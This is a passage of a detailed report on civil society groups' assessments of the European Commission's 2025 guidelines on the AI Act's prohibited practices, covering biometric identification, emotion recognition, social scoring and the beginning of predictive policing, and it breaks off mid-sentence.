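# Civil society assessments of the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices

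## The bans, the guidelines and the groups that assessed them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5 bans a short list of AI practices, and those bans have applied since 2 February 2025. On 4 February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how it interprets them. Human rights and digital rights organisations had spent that winter telling the Commission what the guidelines should contain, because several of the bans depend on words that are open to interpretation, such as "untargeted" or "solely". A narrow reading of one such word can exclude a whole class of systems from the law.

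The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. Article 5 prohibits the top tier, practices that the legislators judged to pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights and EU values. The Act permits high-risk systems, the second tier, subject to requirements such as risk management and documentation. Systems in the third tier face only transparency requirements. All other systems are free of obligations under the Act, though companies may sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

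### The eight original bans

Article 5(1) originally held eight bans, lettered (a) to (h). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) contain a table of them, which comes down to this:

- (a) Manipulation: systems that distort behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.
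- (b) Exploitation: systems that do the same by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
- (c) Social scoring: systems that evaluate people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, leading to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.
- (d) Individual crime prediction: systems that assess the risk of a person committing a criminal offence, based solely on profiling (automated evaluation of someone from personal data) or on personality traits.
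- (e) Untargeted scraping: systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or CCTV footage.
- (f) Emotion recognition: systems that infer emotions at the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- (g) Biometric categorisation: systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, sexual orientation or sex life, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or membership of a trade union, with an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets.
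- (h) Real-time remote biometric identification: live identification of people in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, except in searches for certain victims and suspects and to prevent specific threats.

The first seven bans cover placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it. They therefore apply to both the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Ban (h) covers only use, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview of Article 5 by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. So selling a live facial recognition system to a police force does not in itself breach the ban.

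Each ban applies only if all of its conditions are met. A chatbot that deceives its users falls outside ban (a) if it is not likely to cause them significant harm. A crime prediction system falls outside ban (d) if it relies on something besides profiling and personality traits. Much of the argument between the Commission and its critics is therefore about single phrases.

Most systems that fall under an exception to Article 5 will count as high-risk, as the Bundesnetzagentur notes, so the Act will still regulate them. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the network European Digital Rights and eight other organisations, an amending law that EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for many systems and to August 2028 for others. The same law added two bans to Article 5, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate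 material and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. The 2025 guidelines do not cover these bans, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

### The status of the guidelines

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidance on the bans. The English text of February 2025 is about 135 pages long. Remote biometric identification takes up about 40 pages, manipulation and exploitation together 32, and untargeted scraping barely three. These lengths are a poor guide to importance. The chapters on biometric identification are long because Article 5(2) to (7) attaches conditions to every permitted use, including an impact assessment and prior authorisation by a court or an independent authority.

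The European Commission states near the beginning of the guidelines that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A national authority could in principle read a ban more broadly or more narrowly than the Commission does. The guidelines still carry weight in practice. The Bundesnetzagentur based its public explanation of the bans on them, and a company in Germany that wants to know whether its product is legal will probably start there.

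The Commission released the guidelines on 4 February as a draft. Its covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), approved only the content. The Commission was to adopt the guidelines formally once all the language versions existed, and they would become applicable only then. The Bundesnetzagentur gives 29 July 2025 as the date from which all official languages were available, which puts formal adoption at the end of that month. The bans themselves applied directly from 2 February, so for nearly six months companies and authorities had binding prohibitions but only a provisional explanation of them.

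The bans also had few enforcers. According to Pingen's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale against EU rules, are mainly responsible for enforcing the bans. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. But member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and ANSA's *AI Act bans come into force* (2025) concluded that there would be no real public enforcement before then.

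### The consultation

The Commission's AI Office, the unit that oversees the Act, consulted on the guidelines from 13 November to 11 December 2024. The questionnaire covered both the bans and the Act's definition of an "AI system", which determines what the law applies to. Companies, public authorities, academics, trade unions and civil society groups could reply.

Several groups objected to how the Commission consulted on the guidelines. EDRi's *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*, a joint statement from January 2025 signed by 23 organisations and four individuals, ends with their complaints. The signatories said they had little advance notice, a short time to answer and no draft of the guidelines to comment on. They also objected to a lack of accessible formats, and to strict character limits on questions that they called complicated and at times leading.

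Most of this matches the questionnaire, which Access Now's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024) reproduces with the group's answers. Respondents had four weeks, and the form was available only in English. The boxes for explaining a view on the definition of AI held 1,500 characters, or about 230 words. Question 2 asked for examples of software that does *not* fall under the definition, with no matching request for examples that do. The signatories worried that answers to a question phrased this way could only narrow the definition.

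The Commission had reasons for the design: it told respondents that the Act already fixed the legal concepts and that it wanted practical examples to illustrate them. Question 2 asked about exclusions because a recital of the Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles) distinguishes AI from simpler traditional software, and the Commission wanted a method for drawing that line. This doesn't explain why the question covered nothing else, and both Access Now and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a group that works to protect civic freedoms, used the answer box to dispute it. In its *Multi-stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024), ECNL recommended presuming that all algorithmic and predictive systems fall under the Act until someone proves otherwise in the individual case.

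A Euractiv report of 21 November 2024, listed on Access Now's *EU AI Act* page, gives some further support to the complaint about the missing draft. Its headline was "Commission sitting on detailed draft guidelines with prohibited AI deadline looming". If the headline was right, a detailed text existed while respondents were answering questions without it. The consultation papers did contain a few proposed readings, and the signatories attacked two of them, on facial image databases and on the labelling of biometric data. The Commission has since changed its practice, publishing draft guidelines for the two bans that began to apply in December 2026. It invited comments until 8 January 2027, so the final guidance will again arrive after the bans.

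### The joint statement

A civil society coalition on the AI Act and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition wrote the joint statement. The signatories include digital rights groups such as EDRi, Access Now and Panoptykon Foundation, as well as the European Disability Forum, the European Network Against Racism, the Border Violence Monitoring Network and a Spanish consumer federation. Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19, Privacy International and Statewatch also signed. The four individual signatories are academics, including Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law.

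Copies of the text differ slightly. AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation* lists 21 organisations, omitting the Romanian group ApTI and the Belgian Liga voor Mensenrechten, and wrongly dates the start of the consultation to December. The web address of EDRi's copy contains "jan-2024", which must be a mistake for January 2025 because the text opens by saying that the consultation closed on 11 December 2024.

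The statement has three parts. In the first, the signatories asked the Commission to keep comparatively simple systems within the definition of AI. In the second, they asked for clarifications of six of the eight bans, generally so that the bans would cover more systems. The statement does not discuss bans (a) and (b), on manipulation and exploitation.

In the third part, the signatories argued more generally that the Commission should interpret the bans broadly because they exist to prevent harm. They wanted human rights law, particularly the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, to be the central guide. The argument is familiar in EU law, where courts often read a provision in light of its purpose. Its weakness is that the Act has more than one purpose. Legislators also wanted to promote innovation, and a company facing a fine of 7% of turnover has a fair claim to know in advance what the law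 forbids.

In the guidelines, the European Commission makes a predictable compromise, undertaking to interpret the bans "in a proportionate manner" that protects fundamental rights and safety while promoting innovation and legal certainty. It ties the bans to a long list of Charter rights, from non-discrimination to the presumption of innocence. This partly gives the signatories what they wanted, but the Commission does not adopt their rule of broad interpretation. Pingen reports that the guidelines emphasise reading the Act's exclusions narrowly, including those for military and national security uses. That helps on the scope of the Act, but it leaves open how broadly to interpret the bans themselves.

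### What the groups published, and when

Civil society groups wrote nearly all of their detailed comments on the guidelines before 4 February 2025. ECNL and Access Now filed their consultation answers on the closing day, within three hours of each other and in largely the same words. Two days earlier, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had sent in its *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (2024), which covers issues that the joint statement does not. It asked the Commission to treat behavioural advertising as a banned manipulative technique, along with recommender systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. CAIDP Europe, an AI policy group, wanted the guidelines to recognise "dark patterns" (interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make) as manipulative or deceptive. The Greek group Homo Digitalis (2024) also took part in the consultation.

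The joint statement came next, followed by press comment as the deadline approached. On 28 January, *EU lacks guidance on AI prohibitions, as rules start to apply* (Kroet, 2025) quoted Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, who found it "really worrying" that the guidelines had still not appeared. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now criticised the law itself: "If a prohibition contains exceptions, it is not a prohibition anymore." Neither could have been judging the guidelines, because nobody outside the institutions had officially seen them.

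AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) is an overview of the Act rather than an assessment of the guidelines, which date from the same month. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, listed manipulation, exploitation, certain forms of social scoring, untargeted scraping and live facial recognition by police as prohibited practices. It called predictive policing, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition "partially banned". It also noted that the bans do not cover retrospective identification, in which police run recorded material through facial recognition; systems used solely for national security; or the export of banned systems to countries outside the EU.

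AlgorithmWatch's short guide is useful but simplifies in places. It puts live facial recognition in the first group despite the exceptions. Its entry on social scoring mentions only the use of data from an unrelated context, but unjustified or disproportionate treatment can trigger the ban on its own. AlgorithmWatch also wrote that the ban on biometric categorisation does not apply to law enforcement authorities, but the exception in the Commission's table is narrower and covers the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired datasets. The guide also lists tiredness as an emotional state, while the Bundesnetzagentur, following the guidelines, treats it as a physical state, which the ban does not cover.

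No detailed assessment of the published guidelines by EDRi or ECNL is known as of December 2026. Access Now's AI Act page lists two press articles from 6 February 2025, one from the Financial Times and one from Politico about loopholes for police, but no analysis by Access Now itself. Liberties, a European civil liberties network, and Fair Trials, which campaigns on criminal justice, did not sign the joint statement. Liberties had earlier worked with ECNL on European Civic Forum's *Packed with loopholes*, a critique of the Act written before the guidelines came out. It is unclear whether Liberties, Fair Trials, Amnesty or ARTICLE 19 have separately assessed the published text.

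The groups' later publications are mostly about the Act. In *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* (April 2025), Statewatch, which monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, announced a report on security uses of AI and argued that exemptions leave police and migration authorities many ways to use supposedly banned techniques. EDRi's June 2026 paper has nine authors, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty, ARTICLE 19 and ECNL. They complained to lawmakers that emotion recognition remains lawful in policing and migration, that it is still allowed elsewhere for "health and safety" reasons, and that European companies can still export systems they are banned from selling at home.

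## Facial recognition, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition

Four of the eight original bans concern biometric data, which a computer derives from someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, way of walking or typing rhythm. The European Commission reads the term broadly. Unlike EU data protection law, the AI Act doesn't require biometric data to allow or confirm a person's unique identification (paragraph 252). A system that infers a mood from a voice can therefore fall under a ban even if it can't identify the speaker. Most disputes were about the other conditions in each ban.

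### Untargeted scraping

Ban (e) applies only if an AI system scrapes faces from the internet or CCTV footage, without a specific target, for a facial recognition database (paragraph 224). The groups named Clearview AI and PimEyes as companies they expected the ban to cover. Customers upload a photo of someone and, according to Access Now, the companies search their own stores of biometric data and return matches, which may include links to social media accounts, event photos and online profiles.

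A definition in the Commission's consultation paper could have let Clearview AI and PimEyes avoid the ban. It described a facial recognition database as a technology that matches a face "against a database of faces". In January 2025, the signatories of the joint statement pointed out that both companies claim to store only biographical information or web addresses, not facial images. Such a company could argue that it has no database of faces, so the ban doesn't apply to its scraper. The signatories asked the Commission to delete the definition.

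The European Commission kept the definition but loosened it. The database may be temporary or decentralised, and it only has to be usable for facial recognition (paragraph 226). In paragraph 232 the Commission describes a company that scrapes faces from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Venmo, turns them into mathematical representations and compares customers' photos with them. The description fits Clearview AI, though the Commission doesn't name it. The company in the example keeps the photographs, but one that discarded them would probably still be covered, because a list of face representations with web addresses is enough to recognise people.

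PimEyes is a harder case. The Commission treats a system that takes a picture and searches the internet for the same face as *targeted* scraping, and finds it "questionable" whether the matches would appear in a database at all (paragraph 233). PimEyes could describe itself in those terms. But if Access Now is right that the company searches a store it built beforehand, the earlier collection of faces was untargeted, and paragraph 231 keeps untargeted scraping under the ban even where a system combines it with targeted searches. The Commission partly met the request, but it could have settled the matter with one more sentence about search engines that index faces in advance.

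The groups also wanted scraping to count as targeted only if the faces were linked to a crime. ECNL cited a Court of Justice ruling on the retention of communications data, and warned that someone could otherwise scrape the faces of all protesters, or of everyone from one country, and call this targeting. The Commission refused. It considers scraping targeted if it is aimed at a "pre-defined group of persons", such as a group of victims whom police want to identify (paragraph 229). The Act's wording supports this reading, since the ban doesn't mention a link to crime. The Commission added the safeguard that scraping one group after another is illegal if the result is functionally the same as untargeted scraping (paragraph 230). A single sweep for protesters' faces doesn't obviously meet that test, so the gap ECNL identified remains.

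Another gap concerns databases built before the ban applied. If a company no longer expands such a database by AI-enabled untargeted scraping, only data protection law governs it (paragraph 236). Clearview AI could therefore stop scraping and keep searching the faces it already has without breaching ban (e). It would still have a problem under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in the Commission's view offers no legal basis for building such a database (paragraph 238).

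### Live and retrospective identification

Ban (h) covers the use of a remote biometric identification system in real time, in a publicly accessible space, for law enforcement (paragraph 295). The groups' requests mostly concerned the terms "real time" and "remote".

Identification is real-time if it happens without "significant delay", but the Act gives no figure. It counts limited short delays as real-time so that police can't evade the ban by briefly delaying the identification. The signatories of the joint statement wanted a significant delay to mean at least 24 hours after capture. The Commission preferred to decide case by case, but said a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left "the place where the biometric data was taken" (paragraph 310).

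Suppose a protest in a city square ends at 5 p.m., and at 9 p.m. the police run CCTV footage of it through a face database to find out who took part. Under the 24-hour rule, the search is real-time because the delay is only four hours, so it is illegal unless an exception applies. Under the Commission's reading, the delay is significant because the protesters have almost certainly gone home, so the search is retrospective and ban (h) does not apply. If the police ran the footage at 4 p.m., with the crowd still in the square, the search would be real-time under the Commission's reading too. A march would be harder to classify, because a marcher leaves one camera's view within minutes and the Commission doesn't explain how large "the place" is.

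The Commission refused the 24-hour rule. It says it treats live systems more strictly because they let police track people and act at once, with little opportunity to check or correct a match (paragraphs 293 and 311). This argument is strong for wrongful arrests but weaker for protests, since people may also stay home if they expect to be identified the next morning.

The Commission discusses a very similar case in section 10.8 of the guidelines. Police want to identify the organiser of a protest who failed to notify the authorities, an offence that carries up to six months in prison in the country concerned. They extract CCTV footage and compare it with photographs from social media. The Commission concludes that the AI Act does not prohibit this, but adds in a footnote that it is "questionable" whether the search is strictly necessary, as EU data protection rules for police require. The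 Commission based the scenario on *Glukhin v Russia*, which the footnote cites. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights found facial recognition disproportionate. A police force that read only the main text could easily conclude that such a search is lawful.

Access Now and the other signatories also called for a full ban on retrospective identification by public and private bodies. Guidelines could not have imposed such a ban, because the Act expressly permits police to use retrospective identification, which it classifies as high-risk and subjects to additional safeguards (paragraphs 292 and 428). The Commission said those safeguards would apply from August 2026. The amending law of 2026 has since postponed the high-risk requirements for many systems, probably including those used for retrospective identification.

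The groups did better on the definition of "remote", where the European Commission fully met their request. A system is remote if it identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The groups feared that police would put up posters about the cameras and then claim that everyone walking past was actively involved. The Commission ruled this out by stating that informing people is not enough, and that they are actively involved only if they "step actively and consciously" in front of a camera set up for that purpose (paragraph 306).

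Access Now and ECNL also did not want police to escape the ban by calling identification "authentication". Verifying someone's identity means comparing a face with one stored record, such as the photo in a passport. Comparing a face with a list of people enrolled in advance is a form of identification. The Commission partly met the two groups' request. It defines verification much as they do (paragraph 303), and police can't relabel the surveillance of a crowd as authentication. But it also places outside the ban a system at a power plant entrance that compares each face with a database of everyone allowed in (paragraph 305), because people approach the camera knowingly. Under section 10.8, if a nuclear plant's system refuses someone entry, it may also check that person against a watchlist of terrorists and still not count as remote identification. This is hard to reconcile with recital 15,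 which excludes systems whose *sole* purpose is to confirm identity for access.

The joint statement called for the ban to cover the development of real-time systems for foreign buyers. The Commission did not include this. Ban (h) covers only use, so selling such systems is subject only to the high-risk rules (paragraph 291). The request was always unlikely to succeed, since "use" can hardly mean building a product for someone else to use abroad. In June 2026, several of the same groups raised the export problem with lawmakers, who were the right people to approach.

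### The exceptions for police

Police may use live identification to search for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The only other permitted uses are to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life or physical safety, and to look for suspects in 16 categories of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The member state must first have passed a law allowing the use (paragraph 326). Police must also get authorisation before each use, although in urgent cases they can start first and must request it within 24 hours.

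The European Commission illustrates the limits with examples, in which "possible" means that the other conditions must still hold:

| Use of live facial recognition | Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Police look for a kidnapped child within a set area and period | Possible (332) |
| Police scan festival visitors for anyone on a general watchlist | Banned (355) |
| Police look for one wanted drug trafficker whom they expect at the festival | Possible (355) |
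| Police look for a burglary suspect in a residential area | Banned (section 10.8) |
| A shopping mall looks for shoplifters at the request of the police | Banned (section 10.8) |
| A shopping mall looks for shoplifters on its own account | Outside the ban (section 10.8) |

These examples meet several of the requests that Access Now and ECNL made in December 2024. They wanted the exceptions to exclude petty crime and to require clear indications that the person was likely to be in the area. They also asked for criteria for "imminent threats", so that a raised terror alert would not justify general surveillance. The Commission requires a concrete threat rather than a hypothetical one, and a danger of a particular attack rather than of terrorism in general (paragraphs 343 and 346). But it allows police to search for people without knowing their names. For instance, police with information about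 a planned attack may compare faces with a database of a terrorist group's members (paragraph 359).

The Commission refused a request to prohibit permanent infrastructure for live identification. Section 10.8 of the guidelines gives the example of a city whose police install cameras capable of facial recognition near places of worship, venues popular with LGBT+ people and doctors' offices. The Commission finds that the installation "as such" is legal and that only certain uses are illegal. This follows from the ban, which covers only use, but people who visit those places have to trust that nobody has switched on facial recognition.

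Access Now and ECNL also wanted a clear statement that a use may be unlawful even if the AI Act does not ban it. The Commission included one in paragraph 429, citing a Dutch supermarket and two French schools whose use of facial recognition broke data protection rules. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum after the guidelines appeared, also highlights this point, but it is discussing how the laws fit together, not assessing the groups' demands.

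### Biometric categorisation

Ban (g) applies to biometric categorisation systems that sort people individually by their biometric data to infer one of the listed characteristics (paragraph 273). Race is on the list, but ethnicity and gender identity are not. The joint statement asked the Commission to cover both, because inferences about them could lead to inferences about race and about sex life or sexual orientation.

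The European Commission did not do so. Its guidelines cite systems that estimate "age, gender, ethnicity" as examples of *individual* categorisation, but add that all the other conditions must also be met (paragraph 282). They describe the list of characteristics as limited (paragraph 283). A system that claims to deduce race from a voice is prohibited, but one that sorts people by skin colour, or analyses crime victims' DNA to find their origin, is not. The discussion does not mention gender identity. Categorising people by ethnic origin is still at least high-risk, because the high-risk rules refer to the GDPR's longer list of sensitive data (paragraph 287).

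Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees uses dialect recognition software to check whether asylum applicants come from where they claim. Access Now and ECNL argued that the software processes voice data, assigns the speaker to a country of origin, thereby infers ethnicity, and so infers race within the meaning of the ban. The first two steps are sound, and the Commission's broad reading of biometric data supports them. The third is doubtful because an Arabic speaker from Syria may be Arab, Kurdish or Armenian, and the office wants to know the country. The last step depends on what "race" means. A 1965 UN convention includes national and ethnic origin in its definition of racial discrimination, which helps the groups, but the EU's legislators wrote "racial or ethnic origin" in the GDPR and only "race" in this ban. The Commission's example of inferring race from a voice is close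 to what the German software does, but it doesn't settle whether the ban applies. A court could rule either way, though the groups have the harder case.

ECNL also feared that the word "individually" would let authorities categorise whole groups. The Commission confirmed that the ban does not apply "if a whole group is categorised without looking at the individual" (paragraph 282). Nor does it cover sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as headscarves or crosses (paragraph 277), so a system can infer religion from a headscarf without breaching the ban, though not from a face.

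The sharpest dispute over wording concerned the exception for datasets. The ban in Article 5(1)(g) does not cover "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The joint statement said the whole exception clearly applies only to law enforcement, but the wording is ambiguous, because "in the area of law enforcement" can qualify the whole phrase or only "categorising". The Commission's wider reading is better, since recital 30 mentions law enforcement only as an example of where sorting images might be useful.

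The Commission also had a practical reason for the labelling exception. Developers may need to label faces by group to check that their training data does not under-represent anyone, and doctors may need to sort images by skin colour to diagnose cancer (paragraph 285). Access Now wanted to limit the exception to attributes already recorded in a dataset, so that nobody could use labelling to infer new ones. The Commission did not adopt this limit, and it allows categorisation systems to do the labelling. It also did not adopt ECNL's proposal to confine the exception to forensic work.

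If read alone, the phrase "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement" might exempt all police categorisation, which gives some support to AlgorithmWatch's statement that the ban does not apply to police. The Commission does not interpret it that broadly. It gives the example of officers filtering suspected child abuse material by age, eye colour or scars to identify victims and suspects (paragraph 286).

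### Emotion recognition

The European Commission limits ban (f), on inferring emotions at work and in education, to systems that use biometric data (paragraph 245). This condition is not in the text of the ban. The Commission takes it from the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems, for consistency. The ban therefore covers software that infers emotions from typing rhythm, but not software that infers them from the words someone typed (paragraph 251). Neither Access Now nor ECNL contested this narrowing, although the consultation paper had already proposed it.

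The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include recruitment (paragraph 254). Access Now reported that large firms such as Goldman Sachs and Unilever were using HireVue, a video-interviewing system, and accused it of discriminating against disabled applicants. Employers can't use such a system to read candidates' emotions, but ban (f) does not apply if it scores their personality or suitability without inferring emotions. ECNL wanted the ban to cover Rosalyn, which monitors students' eyes, voices and keystrokes during online exams. The Commission permits eye tracking to detect cheating if the software does not also detect emotions such as anxiety (paragraph 255).

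The guidelines permit emotion recognition for training call-centre staff, as long as the results are not shared with human resources and do not affect the employment relationship (paragraph 254). The AI Act contains no exception for training. Workers may also find it hard to verify where the results went.

ECNL asked the Commission to include proxies for emotion such as "suspicious" and "untrustworthy". The Commission partly met this request by covering intentions as well as emotions and warning against evading the ban by calling anger an "attitude" (paragraphs 245 and 248), but it did not list ECNL's terms. ECNL also wanted smiles to be covered. The Commission counts concluding that an employee is happy as emotion recognition, but not observing that the employee is smiling (paragraph 249).

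The medical and safety exception worried the groups most. In the joint statement, they argued that no system that infers emotions should qualify, because the science behind such systems is fundamentally flawed. The Commission acknowledges the scientific doubts, but it could hardly exclude every such system from an exception that legislators had written for them. Instead, it interpreted the exception narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices with the EU's CE conformity mark, safety means protecting life and health rather than property, and employers may not use the exception to monitor general stress or detect burnout (paragraphs 257 and 258). Using emotion recognition to help an employee with autism is a permitted medical use. Measuring stress may be allowed where a lapse would be dangerous, such as near hazardous machines or chemicals (paragraph 263).

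Access Now argued more specifically that the safety exception "can only be interpreted to cover fatigue detection". This conflicts with its correct observation, in the same answer, that the Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion. The ban therefore never applies to a system that detects tired drivers, and an exception limited to fatigue would have no effect. Courts are reluctant to interpret a provision that way. Access Now would have done better to argue for strict conditions, which is roughly what the Commission adopted.

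The groups made this argument out of concern about "aggression detection", which Access Now called the most dangerous form of emotion recognition and said had repeatedly been shown to be racially biased. The European Commission agrees that a system performs emotion recognition if it infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent (paragraph 249). But it does not say whether a school could use such a system under the safety exception. A school could plausibly claim to be protecting life and health, so the groups did not get the exclusion they wanted. Outside schools and workplaces, the Commission is clear that police may screen the emotions of football fans, and that the system remains outside ban (f) even if it incidentally reads the faces of security staff (paragraph 270 and section 10.8).

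The Act itself leaves police and border authorities free to use emotion recognition. Access Now called this "incomprehensible", arguing that the imbalance of power that justifies the ban at work and in school is most extreme in policing and migration. This is a strong criticism of the law, and the groups repeated it to lawmakers in 2026. But Access Now and ECNL also argued that the existing ban already covers iBorderCtrl, a pilot project that tried to judge from travellers' emotions whether they were telling the truth in immigration interviews. They reasoned that a border post is the border guard's workplace.

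Access Now's complaint that the ban on emotion recognition omits migration is a better reading of the law than its claim that the ban covers iBorderCtrl. A border crossing is literally a workplace, and the Commission's definition of a workplace even includes shops and stadiums. But the ban exists to protect people who are in a weak position *as workers or students*, and iBorderCtrl examined travellers, not the guards. The Commission draws this distinction for call centres, which may not track the emotions of employees but may track those of customers (paragraph 254). If the presence of one employee were enough, the ban would cover nearly every shop, station and police interview room, and its restriction to work and education would mean very little. The Act also lists polygraphs and similar tools for migration authorities among its high-risk systems, which would be odd if it had banned them.

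## Social scoring and predictive policing

Bans (c) and (d) cover systems that score people using records about their lives, such as benefit claims, tax returns and police files. The groups won most of the arguments about what counts as a score or a personal characteristic. They did less well on the conditions that decide most cases, which are whether the data were relevant, whether the consequences were fair, and what the police knew about someone besides a profile.

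### Social scoring

Ban (c) applies only if a system evaluates people's social behaviour or personal characteristics over a certain period and the resulting score leads to worse treatment. That treatment must happen in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, be unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did, or both (paragraphs 149 and 164). The score can be a number, a ranking or a label (paragraph 151). The treatment doesn't have to cause damage, so singling someone out for an extra fraud inspection is enough (paragraph 165). The ban can still apply when a human takes part in the decision, as long as the AI's output plays "a sufficiently important role" (paragraph 161).

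ECNL said the fraud models of Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish benefits authority, ran every month and flagged people based on travel history, "foreign affiliation" and "unusual" living arrangements. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm used postcodes as an indicator of fraud. *Maximizing Fundamental Rights Protections in the AI Act* (2025), a Liberties paper from the month before the guidelines, says this led to discrimination against people who tended to be poorer or from a migrant background. An authority might argue that a living arrangement is not "social behaviour" and that a postcode is not a "personal characteristic", so Liberties and the signatories of EDRi's joint statement asked the Commission to read both terms broadly.

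The European Commission's guidelines define social behaviour broadly, including habits, volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules (paragraph 157). They list address, family situation, household members, income and type of car among personal characteristics (paragraph 158). A postcode is part of an address, so a system that uses postcodes meets the personal characteristics condition.

Liberties also wanted the words "over a certain period of time" to make no difference, whether an authority used a system for a day or a year. The Commission partly agreed, applying the phrase to the data rather than to how long the system runs (paragraph 155). A welfare agency's system that draws on years of records meets the condition on its first day of use, but a one-off rating from a single context may not.

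These successes have limited effect because nearly every credit, insurance or fraud score meets such broad conditions, and the legislators did not intend to ban them all. Recital 31 protects lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose. Most cases will therefore depend on the two tests.

### A welfare fraud score under the two tests

The Commission gives the example of an agency that pays household allowances and uses AI to estimate which claimants are committing fraud (paragraph 166). The score relies on a spouse's nationality or ethnic origin, an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work. None of these has an apparent connection with benefit fraud, so the system fails the first test. The agency may use lawfully collected data that are relevant to the allowance, because checking that benefits go to the right people is a legitimate aim.

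Suppose the agency drops the irrelevant data and scores claimants only on declared income and household size. The system then passes the first test, and whether it passes the second depends on how the agency treats the people it flags. Asking them for a recent payslip is probably proportionate, but stopping their payments, demanding the money back and refusing a normal repayment plan probably isn't. The Commission describes a tax authority that took all three of these harsher measures against parents, using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, and concludes that it failed both tests (paragraph 168). A footnote cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a similar case.

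The Danish system would probably fail the first test too, since "foreign affiliation" is similar to a spouse's nationality. Living arrangements are harder to judge. They are relevant if a benefit depends on whether the claimant lives alone, but Liberties complained that the Danish authorities never defined which arrangements were "unusual".

Access Now gave the example of an algorithm at Austria's public employment service, AMS, which divided jobseekers into people who needed no help, people who might benefit from retraining and people it deemed unemployable, who would receive less support. The algorithm used gender, age, disability and citizenship. The Commission discusses a similar system and accepts age and education as relevant, but not marital status, chronic illness or addiction (paragraph 166). The Austrian system's use of disability would therefore be the hardest to defend, while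 its use of age, which Access Now also criticised, would be easier.

Liberties also named a French algorithm used to find errors in family benefit payments. Liberties said the system was still in use even though a civil society organisation had examined its source code and confirmed that it discriminated. The Commission does not discuss the system in the main text of its guidelines. However, a footnote to the household allowance example ends with the stray words "Familiales (CNAF)", part of the name of the French family benefits fund, so an earlier draft may have included more about the system.

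### Migration, policing and the burden of proof

The joint statement asked the Commission to acknowledge that social scoring happens in employment, education, welfare, policing and migration. The Commission did so fully for welfare, giving examples on household allowances, child benefit, student housing grants and support for the unemployed. It was more cautious on migration. It accepts that the ban may apply to a system of cameras and motion sensors that assesses which residents of a refugee camp might abscond (paragraph 155), but says authorities may use data on behaviour in refugee camps to make decisions about resettlement or employment, because the data are relevant (paragraph 177). Police may likewise combine data on social behaviour from several contexts if the data are relevant to fighting crime. In both cases, the treatment must be justified and proportionate.

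These two examples are the weakest part of the chapter. The Act's test is whether the treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, but the Commission asks whether the data are relevant to the purpose. The two tests usually give the same answer, but a refugee camp and a job are different contexts, even if an official finds conduct in one informative about the other. The signatories had asked the Commission to limit what counts as a related context so that authorities could not freely merge datasets, but the Commission broadened it for refugees and suspects.

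The groups were more successful on the burden of proof. Access Now and ECNL reported that Swedish authorities refused freedom of information requests from journalists at Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet, who had investigated the country's welfare algorithms. The two groups argued that authorities should have to prove their systems are not social scoring. Under paragraph 171 of the guidelines, the provider and deployer must prove this whenever a market surveillance authority checks them. They must disclose the types and sources of data and show that any bad treatment is justified. This helps regulators more than journalists or claimants, who gain no right to see this information. The Commission also did not set the "high threshold" that the groups wanted for arguing that treatment is proportionate.

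After the guidelines appeared, the Future of Privacy Forum described the ban's scope as broad but its threshold as high. The Bundesnetzagentur chose a welfare fraud score as its example of social scoring, so at least one regulator treats the groups' main concern as a standard case. However, it carelessly describes ethnic origin as data "with no connection to the persons", when the Commission's point is that ethnic origin has no connection to fraud.

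### Predictive policing

Ban (d) covers predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The legislators reasoned that people should be judged on what they do rather than on an AI system's predictions (paragraph 186).

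The Commission places several kinds of prediction outside the ban:

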